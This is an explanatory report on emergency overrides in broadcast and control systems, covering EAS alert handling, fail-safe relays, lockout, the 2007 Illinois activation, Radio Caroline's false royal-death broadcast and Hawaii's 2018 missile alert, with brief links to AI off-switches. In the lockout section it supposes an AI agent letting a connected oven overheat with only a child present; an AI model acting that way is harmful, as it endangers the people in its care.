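# Emergency overrides in automated broadcast and control systems: design, authorisation and lockout

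## What an emergency override is and what it consists of

An emergency override is a control that takes precedence over an automated system's normal operation in an emergency. Examples include the red button at the foot of an escalator and the radio station equipment that interrupts the music when a flood warning arrives. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, describes the simplest kind. A single human action starts the stop, which "shall override all other functions" (quoted by the legal scholar Perez, 2026, in *The Law of Stop*).

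Engineers and lawmakers have worked on emergency overrides since the nineteenth century, when railways needed brakes that could halt a whole train. Lawmakers who want to be able to halt AI systems now use the older terms "stop button" and "kill switch". Perez objects that the button is the smaller part of the problem. Someone must also decide who may press it, on what evidence, and how the system resumes operation afterwards.

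### Takeover, stop and bypass

At a small radio station left unattended at night, a playout computer, which holds the music and the schedule, might feed the transmitter through a switch. An alert receiver, which monitors other stations and official channels for warnings, can operate that switch. US stations have such receivers because they take part in the Emergency Alert System (EAS), through which authorities interrupt radio, television and cable programmes. Real installations look much like this. Sage Alerting Systems' *SAGE Digital Endec Model 3644 Manual* (2008) tells engineers to wire the receiver between the studio console and the transmitter, so that it can replace the programme with the alert.

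A *takeover* replaces the system's output with another. If a flood warning arrives during a song, the switch moves and listeners hear the warning instead. A *stop* ends the system's output or action. If the playout computer jams and sends out a piercing tone, an engineer can cut the feed, and listeners hear nothing. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda for AI safety, between off-switches, which shut a system down, and override protocols, which replace harmful outputs with safe ones.

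A *bypass* disables one function, often a protective one, while the rest of the system keeps running. Suppose the engineer wants to repair the alert receiver and runs a cable around it, straight from the computer to the transmitter. The music sounds the same to listeners, but the station can no longer broadcast a flood warning. If the engineer forgets to remove the cable, nobody may notice the problem until there is a flood.

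### One override, from trigger to return

The flood warning has to pass through several stages before anyone hears it, and a fault at any of them can spoil the result.

An emergency override starts with a trigger, the event or message that sets it off. US stations must monitor two broadcast sources and regularly poll a federal internet feed, according to *EAS code and Attention Signal Monitoring requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If the receiver's aerial has come loose and the internet feed is down, no trigger arrives and normal programming continues. From inside the station, this looks the same as a night with no emergency. A stray trigger, such as a recording of alert tones in an advertisement, might start an override when there is no emergency.

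The next component is authority, meaning whose command counts and for what. US stations have no choice about national messages, but the same rule lets each station's management choose which kinds of state and local emergency alert interrupt programmes automatically. If a manager leaves flood warnings off the list, they won't interrupt programmes automatically, even when all the equipment works. The receiver's operating mode can also keep an alert off the air. The Sage receiver can broadcast an alert by itself or hold it until an operator releases it, which can't happen if the building is empty. For that reason, the eCFR's *EAS code and Attention Signal Transmission requirements* make automatic interruption compulsory when a station is unattended.

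The receiver then checks the command. Each alert opens with a data header that identifies the sender, the event and the place. The sender transmits this header three times, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a receiver could treat it as valid only when two of the three copies matched exactly. The check has to be strict enough to reject corrupted data but loose enough to accept a real warning that static has partly damaged. Matching copies prove that the message arrived intact but not that it is genuine, since a forger can also send three identical copies.

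After the check, the command has to reach the switch. In the Sage design the switch is a relay inside the receiver, but a station can instead use a separate switch, which the receiver operates by closing an electrical contact. If the wire between them breaks, the receiver plays the warning but the switch doesn't put it on air. The receiver's log may still show the alert as sent, even though the station kept broadcasting its normal programming.

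Scope is the set of outputs and functions that the override cuts or replaces. Mark Persons, a broadcast engineer, writes in Radio World that most groups of stations under one roof share a single alert unit, which operates a separate relay for each station. If a relay sticks, its station continues normal programming during the emergency. A wrongly set selector can broadcast a message meant for one town in several others. Scope also depends on where the switch sits. If a station feeds its internet stream from a point before the switch in the signal path, online listeners never hear the warning.

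The resulting state is what the transmitter carries after the switch has moved, which should be the warning. The receiver records the alert's audio before replaying it, so a failed recording can turn the takeover into a stop, leaving listeners with neither the programme nor the message.

An override ends when a code at the end of the message makes the receiver return the line to the playout computer. If static wipes out that code, the switch could stay in the override position indefinitely, so the receiver needs a timer. The receiver rule, in a 2025 copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, lets operators choose the interval after which the receiver resets itself, with a minimum of two minutes. A longer interval reduces the risk of cutting off a long warning but could leave minutes of silence after a short one.

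### Safe states, and why silence is not always one

A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain for a stated time without causing harm. Whether a condition is safe depends on how long it lasts and on what is happening outside the system. If the playout computer fails on an ordinary night, the transmitter sends out silence, which broadcasters call dead air. They dislike it, but it harms nobody, and the station could stay silent until morning. During a flood warning, the same failure is dangerous because people who would have left their houses stay in bed.

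Stopping a system does not always put it in a safe state. A chemical plant holds heat, pressure and half-reacted material, and Perez points out that an abrupt halt can cause the release operators wanted to prevent.

A *fail-safe* system goes to a predetermined safe state when a part or its power fails. Engineers usually achieve this by making the safe state the one that needs no energy. Perez describes a common process-plant arrangement in which a loss of power or signal drives the process towards safety. For example, electric current may hold a valve in its running position, so that a severed cable has the same effect as a shutdown order. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, likewise requires in its Criterion 23 that a reactor's protection system, on disconnection or loss of energy, fail into a safe state or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

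The alert receiver's relay also has a resting position. According to Sage Alerting Systems, it passes the station's programme when no current flows through it, so the programme continues if the receiver loses power. This seems the right choice, since an unpowered receiver can't broadcast a warning and the only alternative is silence. However, the design is fail-safe only for the programme. The station loses its alerts, and the uninterrupted programme makes the loss hard to notice.

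A relay's correct resting position depends on which other sources use the line. Persons describes a second relay that lets one studio broadcast on every station in a building, for weather warnings that the EAS does not cover. His condition for adding it is that the system "must failsafe to EAS", whatever else is happening in the building, so that a broken studio panel cannot block an official alert.

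Such relays have limits. Telos Alliance's *Omnia.9 Bypass Relays*, a maker's note on an audio processor, describes a relay that carries sound straight through the unit whenever its software is not running, including during start-up. The maker calls this a bypass, but it is a fail-safe feature rather than an override because it works without anyone's command. The relay passes the sound at full strength, so if a CD player feeds the unit and an amplifier follows it, a restart can wreck the speakers. The relay also can't carry audio that travels over a computer network, because it only joins wires and network audio needs working software at each end. A station that has moved its sound onto the network may have lost this fallback without noticing.

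Some functions are dangerous to stop, so a *fail-operational* system keeps them running after a failure. Song and colleagues give driving as an example of a task that another system must take on after a shutdown, since a car moving at speed still needs to be steered. For the radio station, fail-operational design would mean a second alert receiver with its own aerial, battery and path to the transmitter. This costs more than a spring-loaded relay, and it only helps if the two receivers do not share a weakness, such as being in the same basement, where a flood would disable both.

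### Two opposite errors

An override can fail to act in an emergency, or it can act when there is none. Perez describes both with the escalator button.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly, as a prank or by mistake, is also dangerous because the steps halt at once and can throw riders off their feet.

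Measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Boston's authority ran a campaign after the Davis death to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show how much the campaign contributed, since local riders may have remembered the death.

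We can quantify this conflict with the radio station example. Suppose, for illustration, that each source the receiver monitors misses a genuine warning 5% of the time and carries a false one on 1% of nights, and that these errors are independent between sources. The station has to choose how many sources must agree before the switch moves.

| Condition for moving the switch | Genuine warnings missed | Nights with a false takeover |
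|---|---|---|
| The only source carries the warning | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sources carries it | 0.25% | about 2% |
| Both of two sources carry it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sources carry it | about 0.7% | about 0.03% |

With two sources, the station can have few missed warnings or few false ones, but not both. If it accepts an alert from either source, it misses a warning only when both fail (0.05 × 0.05), but it also accepts a false alert from either one. Requiring both sources to agree makes false alerts rarer and missed warnings more common. Adding a third source, as in the last row, improves both figures over a single source because it adds evidence instead of only moving the threshold. The two-out-of-three test on alert headers uses similar arithmetic within a single message.

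So the trade-off holds for a fixed amount of evidence, but better evidence can ease it. The figures depend heavily on the sources being independent. If all three relay the same county office, a clerk's mistake there sets off all three, and a dead telephone line silences them. How far to favour one error over the other depends on the harm each would cause, which differs greatly between a radio station and a chemical plant.

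### Lockout

*Lockout* is the condition in which authorised people cannot reach or use the controls they need. (Factory workers use the same word for the safety practice of padlocking a machine's power supply during repairs.) It can happen even when the override switch works. At the radio station, the manager at home may see the river rising but be unable to broadcast a warning because the password has expired, the internet connection has failed, or the one engineer with a key is on holiday.

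Lockout differs from never having had permission. Perez imagines a kitchen in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The child hasn't been locked out, because the child never had access. A mechanical stop that anyone in the room can use would help there. The station manager, by contrast, has the necessary permission but no working route to the switch.

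Override routes often fail because they run through the automation they are supposed to overrule. Suppose the manager's emergency control is a button on the playout computer's screen. It works in drills because the computer is healthy, but when the software freezes and repeats the same four seconds of a song, the button freezes too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup or override. The NRC's Criterion 24 addresses the problem in reactors by requiring designers to separate the protection system from the control system.

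The Sage receiver, a separate box at the radio station, provides part of that separation. It takes warnings from ordinary radio receivers as well as the local computer network, and staff can work it from front-panel buttons or a web browser. If the network fails, the station loses the internet alerts and the browser page, but the radio inputs and buttons still work. Staff cannot reach some of the receiver's settings from the front panel, however, and they must be in the building to use it. A manager at home would need out-of-band access, a route to the controls that does not use the network or service under control, such as a separate telephone line to the switch.

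Electric power is harder to separate. If the playout computer and the alert receiver share one mains supply, a flooded substation cuts power to both. The relay then returns to its resting position, as designed, and connects the transmitter to the playout computer, which has no power.

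## How an emergency message takes over an automated broadcast station

Most EAS alerts come from the National Weather Service, though the President and thousands of federal, state, tribal and local bodies can also send them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, sets the rules for how stations handle alerts. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) describes two routes an alert can take from the sender to a station.

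In the older route, one station broadcasts the alert over the air, the stations that monitor it rebroadcast it, and so on down what the FCC calls a "daisy chain". The newer route is an internet feed from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose messages can carry map coordinates and other data that the older format can't. When an internet version is available, the station must broadcast it, but must still include the old audio codes because the next station in the chain may need them.

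### The codes and the order they arrive in

The codes are text sent as sound, like the noise of an old modem. The header of a flash flood warning might contain the following.

| Part of the header | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | WXR | National Weather Service |
| Event | FFW | Flash flood warning |
| Place | 017167 | All of Sangamon County, Illinois |
| Duration | 0300 | Valid for three hours |
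| Time of issue | 1520215 | Day 152 of the year, 02:15 Universal Time |
| Sender | KILX/NWS | The weather office in Lincoln, Illinois |

In the place code, the first digit stands for a part of the county (zero means all of it), the next two for the state and the last three for the county. The header lasts slightly less than a second, and the sender transmits it three times. Next comes the attention signal, two tones at 853 and 960 hertz that sound together for at least eight seconds. It alerts listeners but gives the receiver no instructions. The spoken message follows, usually for no more than two minutes, and then three short bursts of the end-of-message code.

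At an unattended station, the alert receiver handles the alert automatically. Its decoder, the part that reads the codes, compares the event and place with lists that the station's engineer has entered. It also checks that the alert has not expired and has not already been handled. If the alert passes, the receiver records the speech, interrupts the programme and broadcasts the whole alert sequence, with the station's own identification in place of the original sender's. Listeners hear the warning, and receivers at other stations read the codes and repeat the process.

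Each station in the chain records a message before replaying it. For a one-minute message, this adds roughly 80 seconds per station, so a station three links down starts its broadcast about four minutes late. Stations can also fail to recognise a repeated alert, because they treat two copies as the same only if their headers match. According to the National Association of Broadcasters (2026), the industry's US trade body, a few small stations edit alerts to suit their own towns. A neighbour that monitors both one of these stations and the official feed may then broadcast the same warning twice.

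### One receiver, many channels

When several stations in a building share one receiver, each station has a relay with two inputs, one for its programme and one for the alert audio. An amplifier copies the receiver's output to every relay. When the receiver closes a contact, current flows through the relay coils and switches all the relays to the alert audio at once, so every station broadcasts the same warning.

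If one contact controls the whole bank, a warning for a county that only one of the stations reaches will interrupt all of them. Separate contacts allow the receiver to interrupt only the relevant stations, but they require more cables and more settings that can be wrong. In either design, if the shared amplifier fails, the relays still switch over and every station they switch goes silent at once.

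A relay also cuts in at any point in the programme. The playout computer keeps running during the alert, so listeners miss a minute of a song if the alert lasts a minute, and an advertiser may lose a paid slot. Some stations avoid this by having the receiver signal the playout computer, which pauses the schedule, plays the alert and resumes. This sounds better on air, but the override then works only if the playout computer is working.

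Before the EAS reached cable television, many cable companies, which carried dozens of channels, had agreed with local governments to install an emergency override that worked by telephone. An official dialled a number at the headend, the site where the company assembles its channels, and typed a PIN on the keypad. The equipment then put the caller's voice on every channel, often over a blank screen or a line of text, until the caller hung up.

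The early cable override let a mayor use any telephone to reach nearly every cable viewer in town within a minute. But its messages had no header, so it couldn't select by event or place, and it depended on a telephone network that might be congested or down. It also interrupted programmes indiscriminately. If a local television station was already showing a map of the flooded streets, the override would replace its commentary with a less informed speaker. Later cable systems used the EAS codes, and some forced viewers' set-top boxes to switch to a single channel carrying the alert.

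### National messages and the Illinois activation of 2007

A national message has its own event code, the Emergency Action Notification (EAN), which only the President may use. Stations can't leave it off their lists, and it displaces any other alert. According to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), certification laboratories test the displacement by feeding a national alert into a device that is already playing a lesser one.

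For a national message, the rules also suspend the receiver's reset timer so that a long address can run to its end. Receivers typically pass the audio through live instead of recording it first. Both measures make sense for a real address from the President, but they are less helpful when the code arrives without one, as happened in Illinois in June 2007.

FEMA was then installing satellite receivers across the country as a second path for national alerts. Lincoln Daily News' *Federal test of Emergency Alert System mistakenly sends message out* (2007) reported that FEMA had one installed at the state emergency operations centre in Springfield on Monday 25 June. According to Radio World's *FEMA to Change EAN Test Plan*, FEMA's contractor connected the receiver to the state's alert distribution system and left it on. FEMA said it had told the contractor to switch such receivers off after local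 testing. The state's system was in automatic mode.

The next morning FEMA sent a national alert by satellite to two stations, in Cleveland and in Richmond, Virginia, to measure differences in data quality or delay across the satellite network. The receiver in Springfield also picked it up. Stations in Illinois and around St. Louis lost their programmes between 7:30 and about 8:00, at times that varied with their place in the chain. TV Technology's *Illinois, St. Louis Stations Impacted by Inadvertent EAS Trigger* reports that each interruption lasted two to ten minutes, depending on when engineers cut the alert off. The usual figure of 500 affected stations is an estimate by engineers; FEMA did not know the number.

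The alert contained no spoken explanation, ABC7 Chicago reported. In much of the state, dead air followed the tones. In Chicago, listeners to almost every station heard silence, then WGN's morning host, Spike O'Dell, trying to work out what was happening, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Emergency Alert System takes over Chicago broadcasts* (2007). WGN was responsible for passing state alerts to the other stations. Probably, WGN returned to its own programme while receivers elsewhere in the city, still waiting for the end of a national message, kept relaying its broadcast.

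The receivers behaved much as the rules intended. They received a valid code of the highest priority and handed over the transmitter, which stopped normal programming for listeners outside Chicago. Checking the header could not have shown that there was no emergency. The same was true in Hawaii in 2018, when a state employee sent a false missile alert.

After the test, the head of the state agency said he had received no warning, while FEMA said it had notified Illinois about a week before. Radio World reported that he also objected to the use of a live code. FEMA answered that no test version of the national code existed, so only the real one could show how equipment would react. It promised to coordinate future tests with states and broadcasters and to include a spoken explanation. The first nationwide test in the United States, held in 2011, used the same live code, but the FCC told stations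 to expect about 30 seconds of audio with the words "This is a Test."

One Illinois engineer doubted that staff on duty would have helped, because nobody at a station could have stopped the message. The shorter interruptions suggest that some staff could end the takeover, although they couldn't prevent it.

### Silence detectors and backup playout

Automated stations guard against dead air with a silence detector, a device or program that measures the sound level near the end of the signal path. If the level stays below a threshold for longer than a set time, the detector switches the transmitter to a backup, often a small player with a few hours of music, and sends a message to an engineer.

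The silence threshold and the delay are both compromises. The threshold might be 30 decibels below normal level, which is a thousandth of the power. If it is much higher, a quiet passage of orchestral music counts as silence, and if it is too low, the hum of a broken line counts as programme. The delay might be 30 seconds. With a delay of five seconds, a pause in a play could trigger the backup, while with five minutes, many listeners would have left before the backup music started.

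The engineer must also decide how the station returns to its main programme. Switching back automatically once the main programme has been audible again for some seconds suits a brief fault, but a loose connector can then make the output switch back and forth all night. A detector that waits for a person to switch it back avoids this, but it can leave the backup playing for hours if nobody checks, since the station sounds normal.

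Stations sometimes broadcast silence on purpose. When a British station observes the two-minute silence on Remembrance Sunday, a silence detector with a 30-second delay will start the backup, which will play music over the last 90 seconds. To prevent this, staff can lengthen the delay for the day or bypass the detector, though they must remember to switch it on again. They can also broadcast the faint sound of a crowd standing still, which keeps the level above the threshold and lets listeners hear that their radios are working.

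The silence detector's position also matters during an alert. If it is placed before the alert relay, it will miss silence caused by the alert, as in Illinois. If it is placed after the relay, it would have put music on air during the Illinois silence, but it might also interrupt a genuine presidential message that began with a long pause. In either position it measures only audio level, so it will miss a frozen computer repeating four seconds of a song or a clear voice reading a false announcement.

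### Radio Caroline, 19 May 2026

British stations keep recordings ready for the death of the monarch so that they can interrupt normal programmes at once. Radio Caroline, a volunteer-run community station, had three such recordings on the desktop of its studio's live playout computer. Written instructions told presenters and managers what to do before using them. Someone opened the files on an ordinary afternoon, and *The Barry Marsh Show* (2026), a decision of 10 August by the UK broadcasting regulator Ofcom, describes what happened.

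The presenter was streaming the show from another location to the studio computer, which passed it to the transmitters. At 14:05, a member of staff doing maintenance on that computer played the files. The station said this was out of curiosity. Playing them stopped the presenter's stream and put the recordings on air in the middle of a song. Listeners heard three announcements that King Charles III had died, one of which added that the news media had confirmed it. They then heard the national anthem and one of the announcements again.

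When the member of staff realised what was happening, they stopped the files, then "panicked and left the premises". Stopping the files did not restore the stream. For about 16 minutes, digital radio listeners heard nothing, while AM listeners heard continuous music from a backup. Ofcom does not say what started the backup or why digital radio had none. The music may have made matters worse for AM listeners, because the false announcement had promised "suitable continuous music" as a mark of respect.

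The people who could have corrected the error were slow to learn of it. The presenter had no sign of being off air, since only someone listening to the station's output over the internet would have noticed. The station director was monitoring the AM signal but was on a call when the announcement went out. When he listened again, he heard music instead of the show and rang the engineer, who was already investigating. The engineer restored the programme, but reaching the presenter took time because the presenter thought the show was on air and was not watching the phone. Staff then discussed how to word an apology and when to broadcast it.

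The apology came at about 14:35, perhaps ten minutes after the programme had returned. The presenter said that "some information" had gone out in error because of a technical issue, but did not say what the information was. Ofcom found the station in breach of its rules on accuracy and prompt correction. It considered half an hour a long time for an error of this size and found that the apology did not adequately acknowledge the nature of the mistake.

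Radio Caroline at first publicly blamed a computer error at its main studio in Essex, as Blackburn (2026) reported the day afterwards in *Former UK pirate radio station sorry after mistakenly announcing death*. Station manager Peter Moore wrote on Facebook that the error had triggered the royal-death procedure and that the station "then fell silent as would be required", which alerted staff, according to The Express Tribune's *Radio station sorry for airing Charles 'death'* (2026). Ofcom's decision instead attributes the incident to human error, based on what the station later told the regulator. It is also hard to see the silence as part of the procedure, because it resulted from the interrupted stream and the recordings had announced music.

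Radio Caroline has since moved the recordings to an external drive that staff connect only when needed, so a single click can no longer put them on air. This doesn't address the other fault, which was that the programme did not resume when the files ended. A playout system that resumed the interrupted stream, or a silence detector on the digital feed, would have shortened the gap.

### The proposal to replace the box with software

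US stations must process alerts with purpose-built equipment that the FCC has certified. In March 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to allow software instead, and in June 2026 the agency proposed to do so. Switching to software would be optional. A station could run it on one server or spread it across several parts of its signal chain, such as an audio processor and a transmitter. Reply comments were due by 29 September 2026.

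The most pressing argument for the change is the supply of equipment. Sage, which made the receiver described earlier, has stopped producing it, largely because old parts became hard to obtain. Broadcasters say Sage serves about 90% of radio stations, according to NewscastStudio's *Broadcast industry split on Emergency Alert System modernization plan*. A group of broadcasters later told the FCC that only one major vendor of new equipment remained, TV Technology reported. Digital Alert Systems, a hardware maker, replies that Sage's difficulties involve one ageing design, not an industry-wide shortage. The company has an interest in the outcome, as do broadcasters who want cheaper equipment. But even if Digital Alert Systems can meet every order, a station whose Sage unit fails will have very little choice of replacement.

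When a box breaks, a station may have to find an engineer, send the unit back to the factory and wait, whereas a vendor could often fix software remotely. Part of this advantage depends little on removing the box, though. The National Association of Broadcasters itself points out that existing boxes already run on software, and Digital Alert Systems says its products offer remote access, according to Radio World's *DAS Defends Its Cautious Approach to Modernize EAS*. Keeping a second copy of the software at another site is a clearer benefit. Stations have had to abandon their equipment when fire or flood forced staff out, and a copy at the transmitter could take over at once.

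The FCC also wants a shorter deadline because it expects quicker repairs. A station with a defective box can now operate without it for 60 days before it needs further permission; with software, the limit would be 72 hours. The trade body objects that stations test their equipment weekly at most and may not find a fault within three days, but that matters only if the 72 hours start when the fault occurs rather than when somebody notices it. Its better objection is that the fault may lie in a server or firewall that has to be replaced. State broadcasters' associations also asked to keep the 60 days, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *MBA, other associations file EAS modernization reply comments with FCC*. But two months is a long time for a town to go without warnings from its station, and the FCC notes that equipment failures kept an appreciable number of stations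 out of the last nationwide test.

Digital Alert Systems' main objections concern quality and security. Radio World's *Digital Alert Systems Warns of Risks in Software-Only EAS Proposal* reported that the FCC has no established process for certifying alert software separately from hardware, and that the company asked which updates would need new approval. The company also argues that networked software gives attackers more ways in, and that stations would take over security work they may lack the skill to do. Sage answers that the risks are the same as for any other computer in a broadcast building. The FCC adopted new security rules in the same order because of forged alerts, and it tentatively agrees with Digital Alert Systems on certification. It would require tests of the software on representative hardware and evidence that the vendor has secured it.

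An ordinary crash may be a bigger problem than an attack. If the alert software shares a server with the playout system, a freeze disables both, a common-cause failure that the separate box avoids. A second copy of the alert software helps only if it runs on different hardware and can reach the transmitter without going through the frozen server. The proposal would allow stations to build it either way.

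The FCC and the trade body are closer on remote hosting than on other issues. The FCC would require the software to run at the studio or transmitter, or at the headend for cable, because internet connections often fail in the emergencies that produce alerts. The trade body agrees, citing mobile phone sites that were out for four days after the 2023 Maui fires and for up to three weeks in parts of Louisiana after Hurricane Ida, while local stations stayed on air. Public television organisations asked the FCC not to require local installation, because more and more of a station's equipment is now kept elsewhere, according to TV Technology's *Public TV Stations, PBS Support FCC’s EAS ‘Modernization’ Efforts*.

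The FCC has asked whether stations could run the main software anywhere, as long as they keep a backup copy at the transmitter. For that to work, the radio receivers that monitor other stations would have to be at the transmitter too. Otherwise, a network failure would also cut the backup off from the alerts it was supposed to broadcast.

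## Who may use an override, and who may cancel it

The Illinois interruption arose from how officials used their authority to send alerts, so better receivers could not have prevented it. Designers can make an override available to anyone present, to a designated operator, to two people who must act together, or to an authority outside the organisation that runs the system. They must also decide who may cancel it, which organisations sometimes don't settle until they need to.

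### Anyone present

An open control, which anyone may use, is suitable when a layperson can recognise the hazard on sight and stopping the machine won't make it worse. For example, a rider whose coat is caught in an escalator can't wait for a technician to stop it.

Open access makes misuse easy and hard to trace. Perez notes that London's railway byelaws set a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That rule is hard to enforce when anyone near the button could have pressed it. The owner may also escape responsibility. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court refused to presume that a store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly and a customer fell, because anyone nearby could have pressed the stop button.

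A control that anyone may use also leaves nobody in particular responsible for using it. Security footage of the fatal escalator accident at Davis station shows more than a dozen people passing the trapped man and two briefly trying to help, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which drew on Boston news coverage. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, which brought transit staff to the scene, but Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee who stopped the escalator arrived.

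The footage can't show why nobody pressed the button. Some riders may have thought the man was drunk or asleep. The two who pulled at him evidently saw that something was wrong, so they may not have noticed the button or known that they were allowed to use it. Perez cites research by Philpot and colleagues, who found from CCTV footage that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to interpret than a man lying still, so the finding may have little relevance to an accident like this one.

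WHDH (2026) reported that the rider who pressed the button in the July accident was just ahead of the trapped woman and may have seen her fall. The woman injured only her hand.

Davis station also had a designated operator. According to Infobae, the inspector on duty had started at 4:45, shortly before the fall, and was working through the station's opening tasks. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant, argued that the transit authority had breached the strict duty of care that the law places on public transport. Whether or not a court would agree, the station still needed someone whose job was to watch the escalator, even with the open button.

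### A designated operator

Restricting an override to designated operators suits hazards that take training to recognise and systems, such as chemical plants, where a badly handled stop can itself cause harm. US federal law therefore assigns the emergency shutdown of such plants to "qualified operators".

The person who sees the danger may not have the authority to shut the plant down. Perez explains that federal law gives workers without that authority only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. A worker who smells gas can therefore leave, but leaving doesn't stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

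Railways also separate raising an alarm from deciding how to respond. A passenger can pull the alarm, but the driver and controllers check it and coordinate the stop with other trains. This works only if the alarm reaches them and they take it seriously.

The designated operator may also see the danger and carry on. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing, so pilots probably come to believe that continuing is safe.

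In case the operator is absent, organisations can name a deputy or keep a break-glass account, which is a closely logged emergency credential that someone else can use. However, either arrangement gives more people access.

### When an open control costs less

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when open access is worth the misuse it allows. Suppose a machine has one real emergency every ten years. With an open control, people stop it needlessly four times a year, but they act quickly in an emergency, and the loss is only 10 units. With a restricted control, there is one needless stop every five years, but the delay in finding an operator raises the loss per emergency to 100 units.

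If each needless stop costs *c* units, the yearly costs are:

- open control: 4*c* + (0.1 × 10) = 4*c* + 1
- restricted control: 0.2*c* + (0.1 × 100) = 0.2*c* + 10

The two are equal when 3.8*c* = 9, so the open control is cheaper while *c* is below about 2.4.

| Cost of one needless stop | Open control, per year | Restricted control, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 10.6 |
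| 10 | 41 | 12 |

The result depends heavily on how often emergencies happen. If there is one a year, the open control leads to smaller losses as long as a needless stop causes a loss of less than about 24 units. If there is one a century, that threshold falls to about 0.24 units.

It also depends on people using the open control. Bystanders sometimes do nothing, as at Davis station. If they act in only half of emergencies, and the loss is 100 units in the other half, the average loss per emergency rises from 10 to 55. With the open control, the average annual loss is then 4*c* + 5.5, and the limit drops from 2.4 to about 1.2. A campaign that teaches riders to use the button may therefore be worth more than its effect on any single accident, provided it doesn't also encourage pranks.

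The harm a needless stop causes depends partly on design. Washington's escalators have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). If the emergency button did the same, pranks would do less harm, but a trapped rider would be dragged further. The harm from a false public warning depends mostly on how many people receive it and how long they believe it. An agency that can correct a false warning within two minutes can safely let more people send warnings than one that takes half an hour.

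### Two people together

Some overrides can do so much harm if misused that even a trained operator shouldn't use them alone. Requiring two people to agree makes sense for an action that would affect many people at once, if the emergency leaves time for the second person to check. Hawaii did not require a second person's agreement in January 2018, when an employee sent the public a false missile alert.

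On the morning of 13 January, during a shift change, the night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency telephoned the day staff to start an unannounced missile drill. The drill opened with a recording that included the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL" (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the FCC). One warning officer wrote that he had believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent an alert to mobile phones and broadcasters telling people to seek immediate shelter from an incoming missile.

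The day supervisor could have stopped him but was not in the watch centre. The night supervisor had mentioned the drill only minutes earlier, without written notice, and the day supervisor assumed that only the night shift would take part.

McGinnis argued that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person thought the attack was real. This is convincing for Hawaii, but a two-person rule works only if the two people judge separately. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", both officers might have believed it, and the second approval would only have added a delay. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a one-minute check is tolerable but a ten-minute search for a colleague is not.

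No broadcaster or phone company could act as the second person because, as McGinnis explained, neither the EAS nor the separate system for mobile phones lets them question an alert. Most broadcasters' equipment repeated the false alert within seconds. A few stations did not carry it because they had not set their receivers to forward such messages automatically. Their listeners avoided a false alarm that morning, but in a real attack they would have received no warning from those stations. The FCC understood that the stations would forward such alerts in future.

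After the incident, Hawaii began to require two people to approve both tests and live alerts, according to Fowlkes (2018) in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*. The FCC's advice to other authorities was narrower, recommending a second credentialed person for high-impact alerts that would reach a significant share of the population. That limit makes sense for a county office with one person on duty at night, which could be unable to send any flood warnings if each one needed a second person's approval.

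### The 38 minutes before Hawaii's correction

One person could send Hawaii's alert, but correcting it took 38 minutes. The timeline below draws on the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's same-day account (2018) and later reporting by the Los Angeles station ABC7 on the state and FCC investigations.

| Time | What happened | Who learned of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out | Nobody yet |
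| 8:10 | The state confirms with US Pacific Command that there is no missile | The military and Honolulu police |
| 8:12 or 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert | No member of the public |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media | People who see the posts |
| By 8:22 | Staff reach broadcasters | Some of their audience |
| 8:24 and 8:30 | The governor repeats the correction on Twitter, then Facebook | People who see the posts |
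| By about 8:32 | Staff consult FEMA about sending a correction | FEMA |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert system | People across the state |

The agency needed about three minutes to establish that the alert was false and another 35 to tell everyone who had received it. The cancellation signalled equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not send an "all clear" to phones that had already received the warning. Families who were sheltering still had a message saying that a missile was coming.

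Sending a correction through the same system meant composing a new alert, which nobody had prepared for. McGinnis testified that the drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alarm. Staff had to choose a message type, consult FEMA and write the text while the public waited. According to the agency, the correction went out after FEMA had authorised it. But later that year the Office of Inspector General at DHS, FEMA's parent department, concluded that FEMA has only limited responsibility for sending and cancelling state alerts. The state could have settled whether it needed FEMA's approval long before the alert.

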